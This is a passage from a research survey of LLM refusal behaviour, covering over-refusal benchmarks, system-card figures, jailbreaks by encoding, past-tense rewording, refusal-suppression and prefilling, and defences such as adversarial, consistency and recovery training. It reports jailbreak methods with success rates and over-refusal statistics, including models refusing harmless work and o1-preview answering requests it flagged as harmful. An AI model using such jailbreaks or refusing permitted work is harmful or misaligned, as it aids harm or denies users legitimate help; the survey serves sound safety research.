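By 2024, Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions properly, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write harder prompts in bulk. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. The researchers removed duplicates, then had Mixtral rewrite each remaining prompt as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Its first attempts tended to set the crime in a film or add words such as "legal", so the researchers told it to avoid both and showed it five good examples.

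Three other models, GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then decided by majority vote whether each rewritten prompt was harmful. When they judged a prompt harmful, a model without safety restrictions answered it, and the prompt still counted as harmless if the judges found the answer safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues also made a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

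Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was 0.89. Models that refused more harmful prompts generally also refused more harmless ones, as we would expect if the models differed mainly in their threshold for refusing. The correlation does not measure how well the models distinguish the two kinds of prompt, because models that distinguish them very well would also produce it if their thresholds differed.

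When a new version of a model refused fewer harmless prompts, it often refused fewer harmful ones too, and vice versa. The first version of GPT-3.5-turbo in the comparison refused 57.4% of the hard subset. The last refused only 12.7%, but it also refused only 62% of harmful prompts. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of the hard subset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88% but was much safer. GPT-4-turbo avoided this trade-off. It refused the same 12.7% of the hard subset as the last GPT-3.5-turbo but considerably more harmful prompts, which suggests that it was better at telling the two apart.

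When Cui and colleagues instructed four models to be helpful and safe, all four refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. Most of the jailbreak defences they tested also increased refusals of harmless prompts.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three judges, but it refused 88% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues cite research in which a model's ability to judge prompts was separate from its safety training. If the two are separate, a model can classify a prompt as harmless when asked and still refuse it. But two votes were enough to approve a prompt, so Gemini may have voted against some of the prompts it refused.

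OR-Bench distinguishes modern models better than XSTest does, but it is weaker evidence about what they have learned. One of its prompts asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area, safely and legally, for a demonstration. A model might refuse this because of its wording or because the request is hard to judge.

### Over-refusal in the models of 2026

Developers now report very low over-refusal in their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gives results for harmful requests and for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response to a harmful request passes if it does not facilitate the harm, whether or not the model refuses. A harmless request counts as refused if the model declines to engage with it. Anthropic ran the tests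 without its additional safeguards, first with no system prompt and then with the one it uses on claude.ai.

| Model | No system prompt: harmful requests handled safely / harmless ones refused | With the claude.ai prompt: harmful requests handled safely / harmless ones refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 0% | 99.53% / 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 0.09% | 98.54% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 0.59% | 99.20% / 1.54% |
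| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 0.01% | 99.54% / 0.59% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. If we treat each safe response as a refusal, d′ shows no consistent gain, going from about 4.4 to 4.6 for Sonnet 5, from 4.9 to 4.8 for Opus 5 and from 5.6 to 5.1 for Fable 5. The prompt therefore mostly shifted the threshold for refusing.

With the claude.ai prompt, the newest model, Fable 5.1, handled harmful requests as safely as its predecessor, Fable 5, and refused fewer harmless ones, so the product as a whole was better at telling them apart. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled fewer harmful requests safely than Fable 5, while over-refusal fell by only a hundredth of a point because it was already almost zero. At rates that low, the test can't show whether a looser threshold reduces over-refusal. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's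 safety shortfall relative to Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to inject more safely. A count of refusals could have missed this because the model did refuse the explicit request.

Anthropic also tests its models as coding agents, with 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones on computer security, each run ten times. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both refused malicious requests 90.7% of the time, but Mythos 5 helped with 99.0% of permitted ones and Sonnet 5 with 96.9%. This suggests that Mythos 5 tells the two kinds of request apart slightly better, although the difference is little more than one request out of 61. Opus 5 refused only 83.6% of malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of permitted ones, which is consistent with a looser threshold. Sonnet 5 seems stricter than its predecessor, Sonnet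 4.6, since Anthropic found that it refused malicious coding requests much more reliably but also over-refused more.

OpenAI measures helpfulness on legitimate requests alongside safety on harmful ones. Astra's reported gains on both are the clearest sign among these models of a better ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, because refusing more or less often overall could not improve both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares Astra with the older GPT-5.5 and reports that Astra is less likely to add needless or judgemental caveats to its answers. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because OpenAI built its safety benchmark from difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled well. This selection lowers the older models' scores, so a new model would score better even if it only made different mistakes.

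Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 met far more blocking than Anthropic's over-refusal figures suggest. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, saw the model route roughly 8% of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

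Anthropic's figures leave out the safeguards around Fable in these fields. For cybersecurity, a probe reads the model's activations and sends anything it flags to a separate model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. When a conversation is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. These blocks matter to users but are not evidence of what refusal training taught Fable. They can also change quickly without retraining Fable. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

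### What counts as a false refusal

These results all depend on somebody's judgement that a prompt is harmless. Cui and colleagues compared their panel of judges with human experts and found that it wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts. They calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of the approved ones would be too. That would be about 1,450 of the 80,000, which is more than the number of prompts in the hard subset. The true number is probably lower, since fewer than a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful. But selecting prompts that several models refuse also tends to select the harmful ones that the judges missed, so some refusals in the hard subset may be correct.

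Training on a benchmark makes models look better than they are. XSTest has been public since 2023, and Lu and colleagues used its harmless prompts as training data. A model that has learned that killing a Python process is fine may still refuse a harmless prompt containing a word that XSTest does not include. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing XSTest does not necessarily show a general strength, although failing it does show a weakness. They also tested only short English questions, so harmless requests in encoded form, for example, are left out. Private test sets like those of Anthropic and OpenAI are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot check their labels.

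The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Many researchers search responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", as Kwon did. On XSTest's harmless questions, this method counted 13.2% of GPT-4's responses as refusals, while the human readers found 6.4% full and 2% partial refusals. One response it wrongly counted began with sympathy for a dead hamster. On harmful questions, it counted 7.5% of responses from Mistral without a system prompt as refusals, while the human readers found 23.5% full and 12.5% partial refusals. Cui and colleagues compared keyword counts with GPT-4's classifications for two models and found smaller discrepancies of 2.4% and 1.2%.

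A model used as a judge also makes mistakes. GPT-4 found partial refusals in 5.6% of Llama 2's responses to harmless questions, while people found them in 21.6%. Missing partial refusals matters more now that OpenAI trains its models to give a safe, limited answer instead of refusing. A model can respond to every harmless request but withhold what the user needed, and a test that counts only outright refusals will record no over-refusal.

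Finally, a developer may want some of these refusals. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a question about staging a massacre for a television show. Refusing it denies a scriptwriter some help but blocks an easy jailbreak, in which a user presents a real plan as fiction. Most of GPT-4's errors were refusals to give out fictional characters' personal details, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI might similarly accept these to protect real people. Anthropic openly makes such a choice for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, which block some harmless work to leave a margin for error.

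What a developer permits can also change. Fable 5.1's safeguards block far less defensive security work than Fable 5's did, partly because Anthropic now allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Some requests that the older safeguards blocked as intended would count as false refusals under the new policy, even though the requests and their potential for harm are the same.

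## Harmful prompts in unfamiliar forms

If a model refuses prompts because they resemble those it was trained to refuse, we would expect it to refuse some harmless prompts and to answer harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, such as another language or tense, an encoding or a story. Jailbreaks test for the second error. A model that has learned to respond to harm should still refuse these requests, at least when it understands them.

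### Capability without matching safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that many jailbreaks work through mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read and write from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can follow instructions in forms where it was never trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests. In plain text, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the requests and the expected answers were in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but mainly because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its responses were unclear. GPT-4's greater capability had therefore created a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that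 safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect. Their evidence is indirect, because they could not check whether the developers' safety data contained encoded requests.

Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get a model to answer it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording and 88% when the researchers could try 20 rewordings of each. With 20 attempts, the figure rose from zero to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from zero to 27% for Llama-3-8B. The future tense worked less well on every model. These figures depend on which model judges the answers. The success rate on GPT-4o was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, but 65% with Llama-3-70B.

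Rewording requests in the past tense worked almost every time for hacking and fraud, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telling words, which a model can detect in any tense. If so, vocabulary is a proxy feature here too. But a question about the past asks for something slightly different from the original request, and a history of a crime is often harmless, so some of the failures may reflect poor judgement about historical questions rather than a failure to generalise.

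Developers have since added many disguised requests to their training data, as in the WildTeaming dataset. An early result suggests that such training may also make models refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues put into a role-play, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. It also refused a harmless control question in the same role-plays.

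### Refusing the request or refusing its form

That control was a single question. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, turned it into a full experiment on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, and presented each in three ways:

- in plain text
- unchanged, but inside a template that announces an encoding
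- inside the same template, with some letters swapped for lookalikes

This gives six combinations of content and form. The table shows the refusal rates for plain and encoded prompts, along with the harm gap in percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Plain harm gap | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | Encoded harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
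| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

Under the encoding, Llama refused 99% of the harmless prompts, so its refusals no longer depended on harm, while Qwen still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts fairly well. A test with only harmful prompts would miss this difference, because all four models would look very safe, with Llama slightly ahead. Such a test would also show a great improvement for Mistral, whose refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 38% to 91%, mostly because it refused everything more often. Its d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.0, though the first figure depends on a single refused harmless prompt.

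Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on transformed prompts and found that only one reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless prompts in the same form. They are concerned that researchers rarely measure this, but they take no position on whether models should refuse all encoded text. That policy may be sensible, since few people have an innocent reason to send encoded text.

The template alone explains much of the result for Llama. In a separate run, Llama's harm gap fell from 83 points in plain text to 16 when the template surrounded readable text. Llama refused 83% of harmless prompts because they were labelled as encoded. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference (82 points against 80), and the gap fell to 55 only when the letters changed. Encoding can therefore reduce the harm gap for different reasons in different models.

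A second encoding, with a different set of characters, did not reproduce the first result. Llama refused 59% of harmful prompts and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 18 points. Qwen's gap was 77 points, close to its plain-text figure. Tülu refused 6% of harmless prompts but only 44% of harmful ones. Mistral couldn't read this encoding and refused everything. The outcome depends on both the model and the encoding, so these results don't support a general rule about encodings.

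The judge, GPT-5-mini, also counted a response as a refusal if it only repeated the prompt or missed its point. Leaving out the repetitions hardly changed the gaps for the lookalike letters, but some of the remaining "refusals" may reflect confusion rather than caution.

### What a full training pipeline changed

Tülu's developers released the model at several stages of training, so Zhang and colleagues could see when the harm gap changed. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. The second trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses, and the third rewarded responses that a program could check.

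| Stage | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Plain harm gap | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | Encoded harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% / 45% | 55 | 99% / 79% | 20 |
| Preference pairs | 96% / 17% | 79 | 90% / 61% | 29 |
| Checkable rewards | 96% / 16% | 80 | 94% / 48% | 46 |

The later stages raised the encoded gap by 26 points and the plain gap by 25, so the difference between them stayed at about 34 points. A test of harmful prompts alone would not have shown the improvement on encoded prompts, because refusals of encoded harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%.

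A looser threshold, rather than better discrimination, could account for most of the increase in the encoded gap. The report's other measure, d′, rose only from about 1.5 after the first stage to 1.6 after the last. But d′ is measured too imprecisely to be sure. If the model had answered one more of the 100 harmful prompts after the first stage, its d′ at that stage would have been about 1.2.

### Whether training on disguised prompts transfers

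Developers can easily train a model to refuse harmful requests in a form they know about, even on new topics, but the model may also refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, past-tense rewording succeeded on 74% of the test requests, and the model refused 3% of borderline harmless requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, rewording succeeded on 24% and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. At 5%, rewording never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests, and at 30% it refused 61%.

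Harmful prompts in forms left out of training are a harder test. Adversarial training trains a model to refuse inputs designed to make it fail. *MixAT* (2025) compares training on paraphrases of harmful requests with continuous adversarial training. The second method slightly alters the numbers that represent a prompt's words, choosing the changes most likely to produce a harmful answer. MixAT applies these changes to both paraphrases and plain requests.

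The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first four columns show the share of 40 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. Repeated rewording uses another language model to revise a request until it works. Optimised strings are computer-generated text added to the request.

| Training | Paraphrases | Repeated rewording | Optimised strings | At least one of seven tests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
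|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 98% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Continuous changes only | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 40% |

Training on paraphrases also protected the model against repeated rewording, which is a similar form, but not against optimised strings. Training on continuous changes protected it against optimised strings but not repeated rewording. Protection therefore spread to only some new forms, as we would expect if it depends on similarity to the training inputs. MixAT protected the model against more forms than either method alone, but the model then refused most of XSTest's harmless prompts.

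Greater model size did not guarantee that refusals would transfer to unfamiliar forms of a prompt. In Qwen2.5-32B, training on paraphrases reduced the success rate of other paraphrases from 60% to 35%, but repeated rewording still succeeded 92.5% of the time. The training may have been too weak, since the model had not fully learned to refuse even the paraphrases.

Latent adversarial training makes similar changes to activations deeper in the network. Against a publicly released Llama-3-8B trained this way, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of harmful requests, and the model answered 63.6% of harmless ones. MixAT reports that when the model was retrained with the public code, the corresponding figures were 67.5% and 84.4%. The released version resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests, so a lower threshold for refusing may explain part of its advantage.

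In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) defeated all these methods with natural-sounding prompts written by a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to suit a given response. The prompts succeeded against Llama-3-8B on 88% of harmful requests after continuous training, 94% after latent training and 77% after a version of MixAT. Training the model on such prompts together with continuous changes cut the success rate to 32%.

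This model answered 46.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, the same share as after continuous training alone, so the added protection did not come from refusing more prompts overall. But the test requests came from the same generator as the training prompts, and the two models performed about equally against the other attacks. Training had extended refusal to one more form of harmful prompt rather than to disguised harm in general. Before any adversarial training, the model answered 66% of XSTest in this study and 98% in the MixAT paper, so the over-refusal figures are comparable only within each study.

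Variety within a form did help. Training on 16 generated prompts for each harmful behaviour instead of one lowered the new attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while over-refusal stayed about the same. Training on the generated prompts alone, without continuous changes, also gave partial protection against other forms. The success rate of repeated rewording fell from 30% to 13% and that of optimised strings from 39% to 20%, but random alterations of the text still succeeded 88% of the time, down from 99%.

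Training against one form of harmful prompt can weaken protection against another. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), researchers trained a model never to write the word "purple", a simple stand-in for harm. The model also avoided the French word 99.6% of the time. After adversarial training on optimised strings, that figure fell to 24.6%, about the same as for a model never trained to avoid the word. Over-refusal can also extend far beyond alarming topics. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) reports that one model trained against optimised strings refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions, while the original model refused none.

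### Matching the response to the plain request

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* reports that this training reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of disguised harmful requests, and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. But the model also answered fewer harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, 73.1% compared with 98.1% before training.

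Discrimination between harmful prompts and harmless imitations (d′) rose from about 1.6 to 2.5 on the first harmful set but fell slightly, from 2.1 to 2.0, on the second. Both sets mixed jailbreaks seen in training with new ones, so neither isolates transfer to new forms. The researchers left harmless look-alikes out of the training data to compare methods in isolation, and they expect adding them would reduce the over-refusal.

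A variant that matches activations instead of responses had a milder effect. Gemini still answered 95.2% of the harmless imitations, but attacks succeeded on 52.2% of the first harmful set and 24.0% of the second.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that the usual method, which trains a model to copy a fixed set of responses, makes models memorise the surface of their training prompts. They instead let the model write its own response to the disguised request at every training step, and adjusted the model towards what the original model would have written after the plain request. The new models resisted nearly 99% of attacks that tried to elicit harmful behaviours not in the training data. The attacker was another language model, trained separately against each defended model, so it could search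 for new weaknesses instead of repeating a fixed list of disguises. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a fixed test, but the 99% counts only harmful requests, so some refusals could have been responses to the disguise rather than to the harm.

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which describes a defence that selects a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and adjusts their strength. After training only on plain harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks and over-refused 10.3% of the time. Adding disguised examples to the training data, both human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings, barely changed either rate (96.6% and 10.1%).

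Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, are also mixed. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training still reduced profitable rule-breaking when researchers changed the setting and reworded the agent's permissions. The agent also used wider permissions when it was given them, so it had not simply become more cautious. But *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that models imitating a safe teacher generalised to new tasks much less well than models imitating an unsafe one, although both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks. The two papers' results may differ because a new task changes more than the form of a request.

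### Why a disguised request succeeds

A model that answers a disguised request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. If it does not understand the request at all, it will usually give a useless answer or refuse, and a test may count either as safe. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses, and Mistral refused everything in the second encoding.

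Poor understanding does not explain the main results of Zhang and colleagues. They asked the four models to decode the lookalike letters and restate the prompts, and all four usually succeeded. Success rates for harmful and harmless prompts were within two percentage points of each other, except in Tülu, which decoded 88% of the harmful prompts and 78% of the harmless ones. Llama could read every prompt in the second encoding, but its d′ for that encoding was only about 0.5, compared with 2.7 for plain text.

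Rewording harmful requests in the past tense succeeded against OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview on 78% of requests. In these cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often described the request as possibly harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. Many of its answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker than a direct answer would have been.

Wei and colleagues offer another reason why a model might answer a request that it recognises as harmful. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. When Wei and colleagues added instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 answered 25% of harmful requests instead of 3%. When they reversed the instructions, it answered none. Such prompts may work by changing how the response begins, which matters if safety training mainly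 affects the first few words.

The success of AttentionSwitch fits this explanation too. Changing the strength of a few existing components can teach a model little about what harm looks like in each new form, so the model probably had much of that information already. Training a model to reason about safety before it answers may also help it use what it knows. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that such training cut the success rate of repeated rewording from 68% to 18% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The smaller model may have known less or reasoned less well about what it knew.

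We cannot tell from refusal rates alone whether a model failed to recognise harm or recognised it and ignored it. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out by training a probe on the model's activations from plain prompts and applying it to encoded ones. At first the probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but they had trained it on plain versions of the same prompts, so it could have succeeded by recognising individual prompts. On new prompts it did worse than it had on plain text, and they withdrew the result. The distinction matters because developers need to teach a model that misses harm in unfamiliar forms to recognise it in more of them, but if the model still has the information, they need to make refusal depend on it.

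## How far into a response the training reaches

Some jailbreaks work by changing how a response begins, so safety training may affect little beyond the opening. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and what it has already written. Training could make it avoid harmful content at every step, or just make it likely to start with a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) present evidence for what they call shallow alignment, in which safety training changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response.

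### Measuring the change at each position

Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had only gone through pretraining. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. The trained model and the base model then read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and the researchers compared their predictions for token k:

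D(k) = Σ p_trained(w) · log [p_trained(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum runs over every token w that could come next. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models make the same prediction and is larger the more their predictions differ. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose there are only two options at each position, refusing and answering. If the trained model refuses at the first word with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.10, the divergence is

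0.95 · log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.0 nats

If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.05 once the harmful answer is under way, the divergence there is about 0.001 nats, and the two models behave almost identically.

Much as in this example, the measured divergence in both model families was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues point out that divergence does not show whether a change made the model safer, so they also tested behaviour by prefilling, which means writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue it. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmful requests without prefilling, but it produced harmful content for 42.1% of them after five prefilled tokens and for 57.0% after 40.

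### How an opening phrase can be enough

The trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the trained Gemma model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable". The table shows how often the base models produced harmful content when Qi and colleagues started the models' responses with such openings.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
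|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has already learned that, in ordinary text, instructions rarely follow the words "I cannot fulfill", so safety training only needs to make those opening words likely. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first word times the probability of the rest given that word. If training cuts the first probability from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves the second at 0.8, the total falls from 72% to 0.8%, but the model is as likely as before to finish a harmful answer that someone else has started.

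### Why later words receive little training

Qi and colleagues attribute refusal training's limited effect beyond the start of a response to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the start instead of writing half a harmful answer and then stopping. In reward training, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

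In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that gives another reason. It relies on autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in line with what is already written. They assume that for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the training responses, whether refusals or harmful answers, a probability above 1 − ε.

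When a model is nearly certain of the next token, the gap G in the formula for learning dynamics is close to zero, so training has little to correct. At each of these late positions, the slope of the next-token probabilities with respect to the model's parameters is less than

C · √(2ε)

where C is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the raw scores. If ε is 0.01, the slope is less than 0.14C.

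Training might gradually wear this certainty away, so the theorem also limits how fast ε can grow from one step to the next. It concludes that the trained model's predictions at late positions stay within a chosen distance ε₂ of the base model's. Besides autoregressive consistency, it assumes:

- plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps K, either on example refusals or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses
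- constant upper limits throughout training on three quantities: C, the second derivative of the late predictions (B) and the slope of the loss (G, here a limit and not the gap above)
- a learning rate no greater than (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (αKG), where α is the larger of C/√2 and √(B/2)

The last condition limits how far the parameters can move in total, so the theorem may not cover a longer run at the same learning rate. Lyu and colleagues also assume that the model learns to refuse at the start of a response, and prove only that later positions change little.

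Real models satisfy the main assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. They treat the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. At a probability of 0.5, ε is also 0.5 and √(2ε) is 1, so the limit on the slope no longer shrinks. The theorem therefore identifies a plausible cause of shallow alignment but doesn't predict how shallow a real model will be.

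Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, instead attribute the pattern to token position. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they depend on shorter chains of computation and influence every later prediction. If position is the main obstacle, training deep in a response should be difficult whatever the data contain, but if predictability is the obstacle, training on unexpected refusals in the middle of an answer should work well.

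### Training refusals in the middle of an answer

Qi and colleagues tried this with recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time they included 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and otherwise the refusal came straight after the request. They also trained on ordinary instructions paired with the model's original responses to preserve its helpfulness.

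Prefilling 40 tokens now succeeded on 4.5% of requests, down from 57.0%. Optimised strings succeeded on 19.0% of one set of harmful requests, down from 65.6%, and disguising requests as code succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. So few examples would probably not have worked this well if late positions were inherently hard to train, so the results favour the explanation based on predictability.

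Recovery training gave less protection against prefills longer than those in its examples. When the examples contained at most five harmful tokens, attacks that prefilled five tokens succeeded 3.0% of the time, but attacks that prefilled 40 succeeded 41.8% of the time. When the examples contained up to 25 harmful tokens, attacks that prefilled 160 succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 47.9% without recovery training. The protection therefore extended to longer prefills than the model was trained on, but the model had not learned a general rule to stop whenever an answer is harmful.

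Lyu and colleagues found another gap by letting a response begin as a refusal and then inserting part of a harmful answer at a random point. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat after further training on ordinary refusals, and insertions of 25 to 100 tokens led it to produce harmful content for 77% to 86% of requests. After training on recovery examples, insertions succeeded 18% to 34% of the time, compared with 4% to 21% for the same amounts of harmful text at the start of the response. Training on the insertions that most strongly favoured a harmful continuation reduced their success rate to between 3% and 6%. As with disguised prompts, protection was strongest against the form used in training.

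These results concern harmful requests. Qi and colleagues checked that the recovery-trained model kept its general abilities, such as mathematics and programming, but a model can keep those and still refuse harmless requests.

### Ordering the training data by difficulty

Training can deepen refusals without using artificial half-answers. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of the data used for DPO. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the safety training. They compared the model's own response to each prompt with a safe and an unsafe one, and considered the example easier the closer the model's response was to the safe one. They trained in three stages from easy to hard, adding harder examples gradually within each stage. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a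 reference model, and they replaced this reference with the newly trained model after each stage.

Compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, this curriculum cut the average share of harmful responses on three test sets from 23.5% to 9.9%. Across five kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The improvement extended to subjects that were rare in training. For example, malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts, and the share of harmful responses there fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

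Kumar and colleagues measured depth by comparing the probability of each token in an unsafe response before and after training. Between positions 20 and 100, the curriculum lowered the tokens' log-probability by 9.0 on average, and ordinary DPO lowered it by 3.3. A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely. Ordinary DPO therefore changed late positions a great deal in this experiment, so the conclusion of Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not hold for every real training run. DPO trains the model away from rejected responses, and the responses measured here were unsafe ones of the kind it had learned to avoid.

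Kumar and colleagues also tested over-refusal on XSTest, and it stayed below 2% in all three models. In Yi-1.5-9B it fell from 1.6% to 1.1%, while average attack success fell from 30.8% to 8.8%. If we treat safe responses as refusals, a shift in the refusal threshold large enough to explain the drop in attack success would have raised over-refusal to about 10%. This estimate is rough because the attacks and the harmless questions are not matched pairs, but it suggests that the curriculum made the model better at distinguishing them.

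### Prompting the refusal decision again

A model may still be able to refuse late in a response without further training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses the marker for the start of a chat model's turn. In refusal training, refusals repeatedly come directly after this marker. The researchers inserted the marker again partway through a harmful answer, let the model write up to 20 more tokens and stopped the answer if those tokens contained a refusal. In another version, they trained a probe to detect harmful content from the activations at the marker.

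The table compares these methods in Gemma-2-9B after 500 prefilled tokens of a harmful answer. It gives each method's lowest and highest refusal rates across four test sets.

| Method | Refuses after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Marker inserted again | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
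| Marker inserted again, with a probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last two over-refusal figures count only prompts that the added check flagged, so the model's own refusals could add to them. Recovery training did not increase over-refusal in Gemma, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that it did in Llama-2.

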